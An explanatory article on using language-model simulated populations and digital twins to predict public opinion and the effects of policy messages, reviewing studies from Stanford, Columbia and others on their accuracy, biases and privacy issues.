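# Simulating populations with language models to test policies and public messages

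## What a simulated population is and how one is built

A simulated population is a set of simulated people who represent a real population, such as the voters of a country or the residents of a city. Each person's responses are generated by a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT runs on one. Governments, parties and companies use simulated populations to estimate how people would respond to a policy or message before any real person sees it. Social scientists use them too, mostly to try out experiments cheaply. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard: a researcher should be able to use the simulated data "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects".

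### From one question to one percentage

Suppose a city council is considering an £8 daily charge for driving into the centre and wants to know what share of adults would support it. A polling firm would phone a thousand residents. To simulate that poll with a language model, an analyst would usually need a thousand descriptions of residents instead.

Each description, called a persona, tells the model whom to play in a few lines or a few pages. The easiest source is a census file or an old survey, used row by row so that each persona copies the characteristics of one real person. If an analyst instead draws ages, incomes and car ownership separately, each average will be right, but far too many 19-year-olds will own two cars. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby, Fulda and colleagues, 2023), which brought the idea to language models, based its personas on people who had answered large American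 surveys.

The prompt, the text the model receives, describes the persona before asking the question. It might describe a 52-year-old electrician who lives in the northern suburbs, drives to work and votes Conservative, then set out the council's proposal and list "support", "oppose" and "don't know" as the permitted answers. The analyst sends one prompt per persona, each in a fresh session, so that one simulated respondent's answer cannot influence another's.

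The wording of a persona affects the model's answers more than one would like. A line such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" steers the model toward text that such men have written but also, as Anthis and colleagues point out, toward text about them, such as a blog post on ethnicity. Chatbots also learn from human ratings of their answers, which may reward a guess at the most typical member of a group. The simulated people are therefore likely to be stereotypes, with too little disagreement within each group. To avoid this, some researchers only hint at demographics. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) varied only the title and surname of each participant. But names can bring in stereotypes too. American research subjects tend to associate names common among African Americans with lower social status and a criminal record, and a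 model trained on American text may do the same. Anthis and colleagues prefer to add individual detail until it outweighs the model's assumptions.

The model computes a probability for every possible next word, so to get an answer, the analyst can either let it pick an option or look up the probabilities of "support" and "oppose". *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reports that Nicole Meister, a graduate student at Stanford, and her colleagues found these probabilities to be a rather poor match for the spread of human answers. The match improved when they asked the model to simulate thirty people's answers or to state the likely distribution, and improved further when they first showed it how the group had answered a related question.

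What remains is arithmetic. If simulated respondent $i$ supports the charge with probability $p_i$ and stands for $w_i$ real adults, the estimate of public support is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $p_i$ is simply 1 or 0 if the analyst let the model pick. The council gets a figure, say 43%, which it can break down by age or district.

A large simulated sample can make that figure look more reliable than it is. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The same formula gives about one point for 10,000 simulated respondents, but it accounts only for random sampling error. All 10,000 answers come from one model, so if that model overstates how angry suburban drivers are, another 10,000 answers will repeat the mistake.

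A simulated population can also match the real average while misrepresenting the differences between people. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton, Dorff and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings came close to those of the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. The study also compared regression coefficients, which measure how strongly a trait such as age or party goes with a warmer or colder rating, and 48% of them differed significantly from the survey's. A council that wants to know who objects to the charge needs those relationships to be accurate.

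### Three designs

The council's thousand simulated respondents do not interact, and each consists of little more than a demographic profile. Researchers often call this design silicon sampling, a term from Argyle and colleagues. It aims to match the distribution of answers within a group, so it matters little whether a simulated electrician agrees with any particular real one. The method is cheap, and an analyst can use it with data that statistical offices already publish.

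A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's data, such as earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. The Stanford agents, which draw on interviews with 1,052 Americans, are a prominent example. Digital twins allow a stricter check because a researcher can ask the person and the twin the same question and compare their answers, but they also require far more data. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding emails, messages and social media posts that participants choose to share. This might well improve the twins, but it would also make the database more sensitive.

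In an agent simulation, simulated people act over time and affect one another. The analyst lets residents read the news, argue with neighbours and change their route to work over many rounds, with each round's events feeding into the next, instead of asking each resident once about the charge. *The Simulation of Democracy* (Mio, 2026) ran 45 agents, each representing a type of Hungarian voter, through 100 rounds and 1,965 actions just before Hungary's parliamentary election. This small study of a single election is more useful as an illustration of the design than as a test of it.

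Simulations of interacting people are much older than language models. In a classical agent-based model, a programmer writes the rules that every agent follows, then runs the program to see what pattern emerges. *Political Modeling & Election Simulations* describes a simple one, a grid of cells that start out red or blue at random and then vote with the majority of their neighbours. The grid soon settles into a stable pattern. But when the programmer changes one rule, so that a cell whose neighbours split five to three votes with the minority out of "sympathy for the underdog", the grid's long-run behaviour becomes chaotic.

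Later models had more detailed rules, still written by hand. HPCwire's *Understanding John Q Public* (2006) describes one with 100 agents, each representing one voter. Each agent's memory linked politicians and issues to feelings about them. The agents first answered questions from a survey of the 2000 US presidential campaign. They were then given newspaper coverage of the party conventions and the three debates, and answered again after each event. Chance affected which memories an agent could easily recall and how it interpreted the news, so the researchers simulated the whole campaign 100 times.

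In an agent simulation with a language model, nobody writes these rules, and the behaviour comes from the model's training. This is useful because an agent can respond to a council leaflet or a rumour in ordinary words, including ones the programmer never anticipated. But the behaviour is harder to explain. An analyst can trace the chaos in the grid model to a line of code. If a few thousand language-model residents start a protest against the road charge, the analyst has no such line to examine, and cannot easily tell whether real residents would protest or whether the simulated ones do so only because the training data contained many stories about protests.

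### Four things a government may want to predict

So far the council has asked about stated opinion, meaning what people would tell a pollster. It can check a prediction of stated opinion against an ordinary survey.

It may also want to know the effect of a message. Would more people support the charge after reading a leaflet which explains that the money goes to buses? Researchers answer such questions with a randomised experiment: one group, chosen by lot, reads the leaflet and a control group does not. The treatment effect is the average change that the message causes, compared with the group that did not receive it:

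$$\tau = \bar{Y}_{\text{leaflet}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no leaflet}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of each group that supports the charge. With simulated respondents, the analyst can run both conditions on the same personas.

A simulator can get the level of opinion wrong and still get the treatment effect right. If real support is 42% without a leaflet and 47% with it, a simulator that gives 52% and 57% overestimates support by ten points but correctly measures the leaflet's effect as five points. The reverse also happens. A simulator that correctly gives 42% without the leaflet may jump to 60% with it, because chatbots tend to be agreeable and the leaflet gives them something to agree with.

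What people do under a policy can differ from what they say about it. A resident may support the charge and keep driving, or oppose it and switch to the bus. Language models are at a disadvantage in predicting behavior because their training text records what people say online far more than what they do. Anthis and colleagues discuss a game that illustrates this gap. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, but a player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. Asking for 20 is safe, but the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while the language models in the experiment almost always chose 19 or 20. A government that tested a tax rule on those models would have prepared for people who think at most one move ahead and nearly all behave alike.

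Collective dynamics arise when people's choices affect one another. If the charge takes cars off the road, traffic speeds up, which tempts some drivers back. If shopkeepers organise a petition, its success depends on how many others have signed. Simulating each person accurately does not guarantee an accurate collective result, because small errors can grow from round to round. The underdog rule shows how much the result can depend on how an agent handles a close decision. There is also less evidence to check collective results against, because a city adopts a road charge once and nobody can rerun the year to see how else it might have gone.

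These predictions are hard to test because language models learn from text that includes old polls and published experiments, so a model that reproduces a 2016 survey may have memorized it. An out-of-sample test avoids this by using outcomes that could not have been in the training data. When Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had models re-enact four classic experiments, they took the weaker precaution of changing the details of three. This makes it harder for a model to repeat memorized results, but the underlying findings are still in the training text. A cleaner test uses studies that came out after the model's training ended. Stanford researcher Luke Hewitt and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and found its predictions of treatment effects no less accurate on the newer studies. Miller reports Hewitt's concern that this is getting harder because newer models search the web while they work.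 Researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

The difficulty is worse for the council. If no comparable city has tried a road charge, the analyst can test the simulator on other policies and hope that its accuracy carries over, but can't directly test the prediction about the charge until the charge takes effect.

### From voter types to language models

The idea of simulating a population is more than sixty years old. The Simulmatics Corporation opened in New York in February 1959 to help the Democrats win back the White House. Its scientists, led by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters, according to History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*. One type, according to Digital Trends, was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". The data came from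 old Gallup and Roper polls.

A voter type looks a lot like a persona, but somebody had to write a formula to turn it into a prediction, and the formulas had biases. According to a note in *Election Simulation* (1965), an article on the technique, the equation for Protestant Republicans used 1956 as its base year. Eisenhower won in a landslide that year, so the equation was biased toward Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate in 1960.

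John F. Kennedy's campaign wanted to know whether his Catholicism would lose him the election. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) reports that Simulmatics built its simulation from surveys of more than 100,000 voters, and quotes the company's answer: "The net worst has been done." Simulmatics predicted that further open bigotry would drive Catholics, and others who resented prejudice, toward Kennedy, so the campaign had no reason to avoid the subject. The campaign publicly denied having used the simulator, and it is doubtful how much the simulator added. The historian Jill Lepore, who wrote a book about the company, regards most of its results as common sense. Simulmatics collapsed in 1970.

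In 1962 the CIA officer Orrin Clotworthy wrote *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, an essay on what computers might do for the agency. He reasoned that polling is hard enough in a democracy and close to impossible in a police state, so analysts should instead find measurable factors that move with popular attitudes and feed them continuously into a computer. His proposal was "to bypass the voter himself in this analytic process". He compared people to gas molecules, which are erratic individually but predictable in bulk. For a few especially important people, such as Mao Zedong, he imagined a "stand-in brain", a computer loaded with a leader's experiences and past reactions, which analysts could confront with a hypothetical event. This would now be called a digital twin, and he would not have bet against it by the year 2000. He also noted that if the CIA learned that Tito's popularity in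 Yugoslavia fell whenever people drank more plum brandy, it could exploit the fact only as long as Tito did not know.

Programmers, consultants and academics kept building political simulations over the following decades, and McKelvey's *SimPolitics* covers this history up to the late 1980s. The builders had no general way to predict a person's answer from a description of that person without writing a rule to connect the two.

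Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could simulate a population because it contained many different biases, rather than the single bias critics usually described. Each bias was tied to the kind of people whose writing the model had learned from, and the right description of a person could elicit the matching one. The researchers turned real Americans' survey answers into short first-person backstories, covering details such as race, age, party, ideology and churchgoing, and had the model complete a sentence about how each person voted for president. The completions correlated with the votes those people had reported at between 0.90 and 0.94 in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so that year was an out-of-sample test.

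These numbers are high, but the task was fairly easy. In the United States, party and ideology are almost enough to predict how a person votes, and the backstories included both. The method did much worse on independents, who have no party affiliation to predict from and whose votes campaigns would most like to predict. Argyle and colleagues recognized that campaigns and others might try to use it this way, and warned that it could also help people target particular groups with misinformation and manipulation.

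## The Stanford agents built from 1,052 interviews

The best-known digital twins come from Stanford University. In 2024 a team led by the computer scientist Joon Sung Park interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and built a simulated respondent, or "agent", from each transcript. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that the agents matched about 69% of people's survey answers, which was 85% as accurate as the people themselves were when they answered again two weeks later.

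### From an interview to an answer

A recruitment firm, Bovitz, found a sample that roughly matched the adult population on age, race, region, education and other traits. Each participant received $60 for an interview followed by surveys and experiments, $30 for repeating the surveys and experiments two weeks later, and a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their choices in some tasks.

Interviewing everyone would have taken researchers some 2,000 hours, so they used a program that read questions aloud and transcribed the replies. The questions came from the American Voices Project, an existing study of Americans' lives, so the team could not tailor them to its own tests. The first asked participants to tell their life story. After each reply, the program used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether to move on or ask a follow-up. Someone who mentioned enjoying nature in New Hampshire might be asked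 about favourite trails, while "I am a dentist" needed no follow-up. The average interview added 82 follow-ups to the 99 scripted questions and drew about 6,500 words from the participant.

The researchers turn a transcript into an agent without any training, by giving GPT-4o the whole transcript together with the question. Because people leave a lot unsaid, the researchers also had GPT-4o write notes on each transcript in the role of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. As the political scientist, for example, it noted that one Republican agreed with his party on immigration but supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. For each new question, the model picks the most relevant expert and uses that expert's notes along with the transcript. It then describes the kind of person who would choose each option, explains why this participant might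 choose it, and predicts the participant's answer.

### What the 85% means

The figure comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. Participants answered 177 of its questions twice, and repeated 81.25% of their answers the second time. The agents matched 68.85% of the first set. Park and colleagues divided one by the other for each person and averaged the results:

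$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of a person's answers that the agent matches}}{\text{share that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

If someone repeats 80 answers out of 100 and the agent matches 68, the score is 68/80, or 85%.

Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since an agent can hardly be expected to predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks. But it makes weak predictions look strong. In a later analysis of 150 of the questions, the team found that giving everyone the most common answer matched 59.3% of answers. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so this method would score about 75% without using any information about individuals. That baseline makes the agents' 85% less impressive.

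Scores can exceed 100%. Suppose a person answers "yes" to some question nine times in ten. Two of that person's answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but an agent that always answers "yes" will match 90% of them, and so score 110% (0.90 / 0.82). The agents scored 105% on whether the participant's mother had worked while the participant was growing up, but they did so because the interview had asked almost the same question.

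### Attitudes, personality, games and experiments

On the GSS, the interviews clearly helped. The 2024 paper reported scores of 70% for agents given only a paragraph participants had written about themselves, and 71% for agents supposedly given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology. The team later found that the 71% came from the wrong run, in which the agents had seen answers to about 18 background questions but not the person's age, party or ideology. Agents built as the paper described did slightly worse, matching 56.2% of answers instead of 57.9%. Interviews also made accuracy more even across ideological groups. In the corrected results, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups was 14.0 percentage points with demographics and 8.6 with interviews.

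The team also tested the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, with a 44-item questionnaire, this time normalising correlations instead of accuracy. The interview agents reached 0.80 and the demographic agents 0.55, though the same mistake slightly affected the demographic figure. Agents built from a self-written paragraph reached 0.75, not much below the interview agents, and the paragraph took only a few minutes to write.

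In five economic games, participants made choices with real money at stake, such as how much of $5 to give to a stranger. The interview agents achieved a normalised correlation of 0.66, but their average error was no smaller than that of the demographic agents. The 0.66 also overstates how well the agents captured differences between people. It compares each person's five choices with their agent's five, so an agent can score well by reproducing the general tendency to give more in one game than in another. When the team later checked each game separately to see whether more generous people had more generous agents, the average correlation was 0.09.

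Finally, participants and agents took part in five published experiments. In one, they read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medicines, deliberately or by accident, and then chose between tasks, some of which involved assigning blame. Four of the five treatment effects appeared among both participants and interview agents. Neither group showed the fifth, although the demographic agents did.

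The sizes of the agents' effects were far off. The usual measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. In an experiment on whether power makes people less trusting, *d* was 0.33 among participants and 2.97 among their agents. The paper nevertheless reported a correlation of 0.98 between real and simulated effect sizes. A scripting error had inflated the nursing-home effect about 23 times, and that one value dominated the correlation. The corrected correlation is 0.68, and with only five experiments its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 0.98.

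### The same people with a newer model

These corrections appear in a November 2026 rewrite of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Park and his colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, removed 27 GSS questions that more or less repeated the interview, and added agents that are also given a person's other survey answers. They now lead with raw accuracy and report people's own consistency beside it.

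| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Big Five, average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Experiments, median overestimate of effect size | 8.2 times | 4.9 times | – |

On the old score, 72.8% would be about 92%. The demographic agents did barely better than always guessing the most common answer, so a simulated population built from a few census variables probably won't reproduce individuals well.

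Even with a two-hour interview and a long questionnaire, the agents still predict people's choices in the economic games no better than guessing the average choice for everyone, which gives an error of 0.28. The agents tend to choose closer to the option that earns the most money than real people do, which researchers call hyper-rationality.

The 2024 paper found that agents built from interviews predicted people's answers better than agents built from surveys, but with the newer model the two were about equal, correctly predicting 69.4% and 69.3% of GSS answers. The comparison depends on which of a person's answers the survey agents can see. In 2024 the team hid every question in the same category as the one being predicted, but in 2026 it hid only the question itself, so an agent predicting a person's view on premarital sex could see their view on sex between young teenagers.

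A council that wanted to simulate its residents might not need a two-hour interview with each of them. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries did almost as well as full transcripts, which suggests that the facts matter more than the way people talk. Better models have also improved accuracy modestly. In a test on 50 participants with the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was five points more accurate than GPT-4o.

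All these results come from people who returned for the second session. Another 415 people completed the interview but were not recorded as finishing it. They were somewhat more religious and socially conservative, and the agents matched their answers about four percentage points less often. A government that relies on volunteers will probably miss some of the people who are hardest to predict.

### Consent and access

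A two-hour life story is hard to anonymise. The 2024 paper includes an excerpt in which one participant describes a childhood injury, a psychiatric diagnosis and a long series of jobs. The researchers removed names and some other details, but a friend would probably still recognise the speaker.

Park and colleagues worked with Stanford's ethics board for more than six months on the consent procedure. They told participants that the team would build models to simulate how they might behave, that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more from the same interview. Participants can withdraw at any time. The team promises to honour deletion requests as best it can for 25 years after the study, and to tell participants if advances in the models significantly affect their privacy.

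The team modeled its 2024 access rules on those of genome banks. Anyone could see aggregated answers on fixed tasks, but researchers who wanted to ask individual agents new questions had to pass a review, accept audits and agree not to use the agents commercially. By 2026, academics could apply for de-identified survey responses and the matching simulated answers. The team has not publicly released the interviews or the agents built from them, and it rules out commercial use of either.

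The team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), warns of harm to privacy and reputation and of over-reliance on the agents, and calls for monitoring and consent. The reputational risk is specific to digital twins, because people may attribute a twin's offensive remark to the real person it simulates, while an invented persona represents nobody in particular.

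### Simile and Gallup

Park and two co-authors, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, later founded Simile, which sells simulations of customers, employees and populations. A fourth author, Robb Willer, holds equity in it. The study's design, data collection and first analyses predate the company, but the 2026 revision came after it was founded. The four therefore have a financial interest in digital twins working, although the revision corrects several of their own figures downward.

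Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, in a round led by Index Ventures, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it. *The Human Layer of AI*, an announcement by the investor Bain Capital Ventures, reports a later round of more than $200 million and values the company at $2 billion. Early customers include the pharmacy chain CVS and the Australian telecoms company Telstra. Simile says companies use its product to rehearse earnings calls, model litigation and test policy changes. There is little public evidence for this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Park's statement that the model forecast eight of ten analyst questions on a simulated earnings call, but that result is hard to judge without knowing how many an experienced investor-relations officer would have guessed.

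The Stanford participants agreed only to academic research, so Simile needs other people to simulate. Some come from a panel run by the polling company Gallup. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 panel members gave in-depth interviews for a new set of agents. Gallup recruits the panel by random sampling, so it is likely to represent the country better than a pool of online volunteers.

Gallup is running its own tests of the method. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter report that simulated answers came close enough to human ones to justify further work, particularly on topics the interviews had covered, but they give no figures. Gallup has yet to establish how fast accuracy falls as questions get further from the interview topics, whether the agents reproduce subgroup differences, and how quickly the agents go out of date. For now, it will not use simulated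 answers in its published population estimates or in place of real people in its tracking research, and it promises never to present simulated answers as human responses.

### The Columbia tests

The most thorough outside test of digital twins used different people from the Stanford study. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, is a public data set of over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Twins built from it at first seemed about as good as Stanford's, with a raw accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%. But they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects, and nobody had compared them with simpler personas.

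Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The team, mostly at Columbia University, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each person's twin answered the same questions, with that person's full survey record in the prompt.

The study measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Hundreds of extra answers per person did not make them significantly more accurate than personas with 14 demographic facts, which averaged 0.746. A model told nothing about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

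They did help somewhat with telling people apart. Across participants, the twins' answers correlated with their humans' answers at 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic personas. That is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford team calculated its much higher correlations across one person's answers to many questions, whereas they calculated theirs across many people's answers to one question. An analyst who wants to know which residents will object to a policy needs the correlation across people.

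The averages weren't much better. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on typical outcomes, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten people. The twins also relied on stereotypes, represented some social groups less accurately than others, showed ideological biases and behaved too rationally. Others now use the same data to look for improvements. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) presents a free tool for running digital twin studies and describes the twins' predictive performance so far as mixed.

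These results seem to conflict with Stanford's, where personal data added 12 points to GSS accuracy. The revised Stanford paper repeated one of the Columbia checks. Its demographic agents agreed more often with a model that knew nothing about the person (75%) than with the person (61%), as Peng and colleagues had found. Agents given interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with that model (64%). The most likely reason for the conflict is that GSS questions cover much the same topics as a life interview or the rest of the GSS, while many of the Columbia studies presented people with something new. Other explanations are possible, because the two projects used different models and scoring.

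### From survey items to a new policy

A policy being tested is also new, so the Columbia results are probably the better guide to it. The agents' accuracy on the GSS also varied widely by question. In the item-by-item results for the GPT-4o agents, Park and colleagues report a 97% match on marital status, which people tend to mention when telling their life story. The match was 52% on whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on mass transportation, and 44% on the same question about roads. Random guessing would match a third of the time. Participants repeated their own answers to each question a little over 70% of the time. For a council planning a road charge, these spending figures are more relevant than the 85% average.

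The team's later analysis of the transcripts supports this. The transcripts state the answer to about one GSS question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the rest, the model has to rely on general patterns about people in its training data. It would have to do the same to predict someone's view of a road charge, unless the interviewer happened to ask about driving.

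Even a higher score on the GSS would not show that the agents can predict how opinions will change. Participants took the survey soon after the interview, so it tests whether an agent can describe opinions that a person holds at the time. A council wants to know what residents will think after they have read the leaflet, heard the neighbours complain and paid the charge for a month. The economic games come closer to testing that, because they involve choices with consequences, but personal data helped least there.

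In the five experiments, agents built from interviews and surveys with the newer model ranked the effects well. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92, though the agents typically exaggerated the effects almost fivefold. Such agents might help a council choose the stronger of two leaflets, but not decide whether either is worth printing. They would also be a poor guide to who should receive it. The GPT-4o interview agents showed nine differences between subgroups in how people responded to the experiments, and seven of these did not exist among the participants.

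## Predicting which messages work: the test on 70 survey experiments

The Stanford team's five experiments are too few to establish whether simulated people can predict which leaflets work. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used 70 experiments in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 play the participants, and the 476 simulated treatment effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

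The team later published an updated version in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, compared with 476 and 105,165 in the working paper. Robb Willer, a co-author, holds equity in Simile.

### How GPT-4 played the participants

The 70 survey experiments were randomised experiments run within surveys of nationally representative samples of Americans. The researchers preregistered each one by publicly recording their plans before collecting data. This makes it harder to leave failed messages unreported, so the archive should give a fairer picture than a collection of published successes.

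Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a persona, the message from one condition and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer. They repeated this in every condition with personas representing a representative mix of Americans, then compared average answers between conditions, as they would have with real participants.

Each effect has a predicted value and a real one. The correlation measures how closely these pairs follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At a correlation of 0.85, the line accounts for about 72% of the variation in the real effects (0.85² ≈ 0.72).

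Memorization is unlikely to explain GPT-4's accuracy, since the correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. The 2026 version also found high correlations for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The working paper reported that GPT-4 predicted the results as well as human forecasters or better. The 2026 version describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses and so cancel out much of the individual error. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones worked better than either alone. He adds that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

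GPT-4's predictions correlated less well with the real effects in a set of 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, than in the main archive. Megastudies are very large experiments that compare many interventions aimed at the same outcome. One tested 25 ways to reduce hostility between supporters of opposing parties. GPT-4's predictions for the megastudies still correlated with the real effects about as well as pooled expert forecasts did.

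A council choosing between five leaflets faces a task more like a megastudy than the archive of 70 experiments. In the archive, a model can probably gain some of its score by predicting smaller shifts on subjects where people have firm views. For example, it might predict a bigger shift on an obscure trade rule than on abortion, and usually be right. This doesn't help the council choose between leaflets that are all about the same road charge.

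### Ranking and size

GPT-4 systematically predicted effects that were too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. The correlation does not register this at all. If every prediction is $b$ times the real effect $\tau$, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(b\,\tau,\ \tau) = 1 \quad \text{for any } b > 0$$

so a simulator that doubles every effect, or multiplies it by fifty, still gets a perfect score.

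Suppose the council is considering three leaflet campaigns, and a campaign must raise support by at least four percentage points to be worth its cost.

| Campaign | Predicted effect | Real effect | What the council does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 1 point | Rejects it, correctly |
| B | 4 points | 2 points | Approves it, and it fails |
| C | 6 points | 3 points | Approves it, and it fails |

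The ranking is perfect, but the council pays for two campaigns that fail. It should have run none of them.

Halving every prediction would fix the problem in this example, but the council would have to know that two is the right number to divide by. The newer Stanford agents typically exaggerated effects almost fivefold, and *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the overestimates in earlier work at between two and ten times. The factor can also differ between messages. If it does, the campaign with the highest prediction will often be one whose effect the model exaggerated more than the others, and dividing every prediction by the average factor will not correct for that. To find the right factor, the council would need answers from real people in a similar experiment.

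Ranking messages by simulation is still useful if the final choice depends on tests with real people. A researcher with thirty candidate messages and money to test five can use a simulation to choose the five, and a bad pick wastes little more than one of the tests. Hewitt told Miller that it would make sense to simulate a study on climate attitudes or trust in vaccines before running it, and to use the results to add to the researcher's own intuition. For most other uses, Hewitt did not think there was enough evidence yet to know when to trust the model.

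### Picking out harmful messages

Someone who wants to spread misinformation has an easier task than the council does. The *Nature* paper tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. In Bickley's summary, a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help identify which existing ones would do the most damage.

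The models' overestimates of effect sizes offer little protection against their use in misinformation campaigns. Posting on social media costs next to nothing, so a campaign only needs to know which post is the most effective, and the models are best at ranking. Effect size matters more to a council, which has to pay for its leaflets and so needs to know whether an effect is two points or four.

Hewitt and colleagues asked AI companies to guard against this use as well as the writing of harmful messages. Bickley similarly suggests that AI systems may need protections against ranking, optimising or targeting harmful persuasion. Such protections will be hard to build without blocking legitimate work. A health agency that wants to know which rumour to rebut first would ask much the same question as the people spreading the rumours. Restrictions on commercial chatbots would also not cover open-weight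 models, which did well in the same tests.

### Models trained on experiments

GPT-4 was never trained to predict experiments, so an obvious next step is to fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples). Kolluri's team at Stanford collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

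The main measure was the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers in each condition, where lower is better. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.151 and GPT-4o scored 0.174. Spreading the answers evenly over the scale would have scored 0.203, and resampling the real participants scored 0.125, which is about the best a model could do. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 0.205, slightly worse than the even spread. When a model was trained on three quarters of the conditions and tested on the rest, the improvement was larger, at 71%. This is encouraging for a campaign that has already tested some messages on real people and wants to predict how the next one will do.

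Treatment effects are usually small compared with the differences between people, so a model can roughly match the overall distribution of answers and still get the gap between two conditions badly wrong.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured errors in both individual answers and treatment effects on the same simulations. They used an experiment that tested 11 climate interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small and now rather old models predicted each person's answers, missing by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. Two ordinary regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to human data, missed by about 23. On treatment effects, though, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. Across countries, the two kinds of error were barely correlated (0.10).

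Li and Ji also chose between prompts by comparing simulated answers with those of people who had received no intervention, as an analyst with good polling data but no experiment would have to. The prompt that showed the model examples from similar respondents gave the most realistic answers in all three models, but it made the predicted treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effects on pro-environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

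Other researchers have therefore trained a model on the effects themselves. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a model fine-tuned partly on experiments from management and psychology journals. Researchers rarely publish individual participants' answers, so the team generated virtual participants whose answers reproduced the published averages, spreads and treatment effects of 63 studies. On 15 studies held back from training, Chiron got the direction of the effect right 90.5% of the time. For the 25 effects whose size the team could compare, its average error in Cohen's *d* was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for the leading general-purpose models.

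Those last figures look absurd, given that psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large. Ye and colleagues attribute them to the lack of variety among simulated people. Cohen's *d* divides the average change by the spread of answers, so a tiny spread can make it very large. If a message moves both real and simulated people by half a point on a seven-point scale, but the spread is 1.5 points for real answers and only 0.25 for simulated ones, *d* is 0.33 for the real people and 2 for the simulated people.

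A campaign that cares only about the half point would have got the right answer from either group, so Chiron's practical advantage is probably smaller than the comparison suggests. Its remaining error is also about as large as what psychologists call a small effect, and many real messages have smaller effects than that.

### Small differences in wording

Campaigns often want to compare two versions of a message. Companies do this with A/B tests, which show each visitor one version at random and count the clicks. The website Upworthy ran 32,487 such tests on its headlines between January 2013 and April 2015, according to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026).

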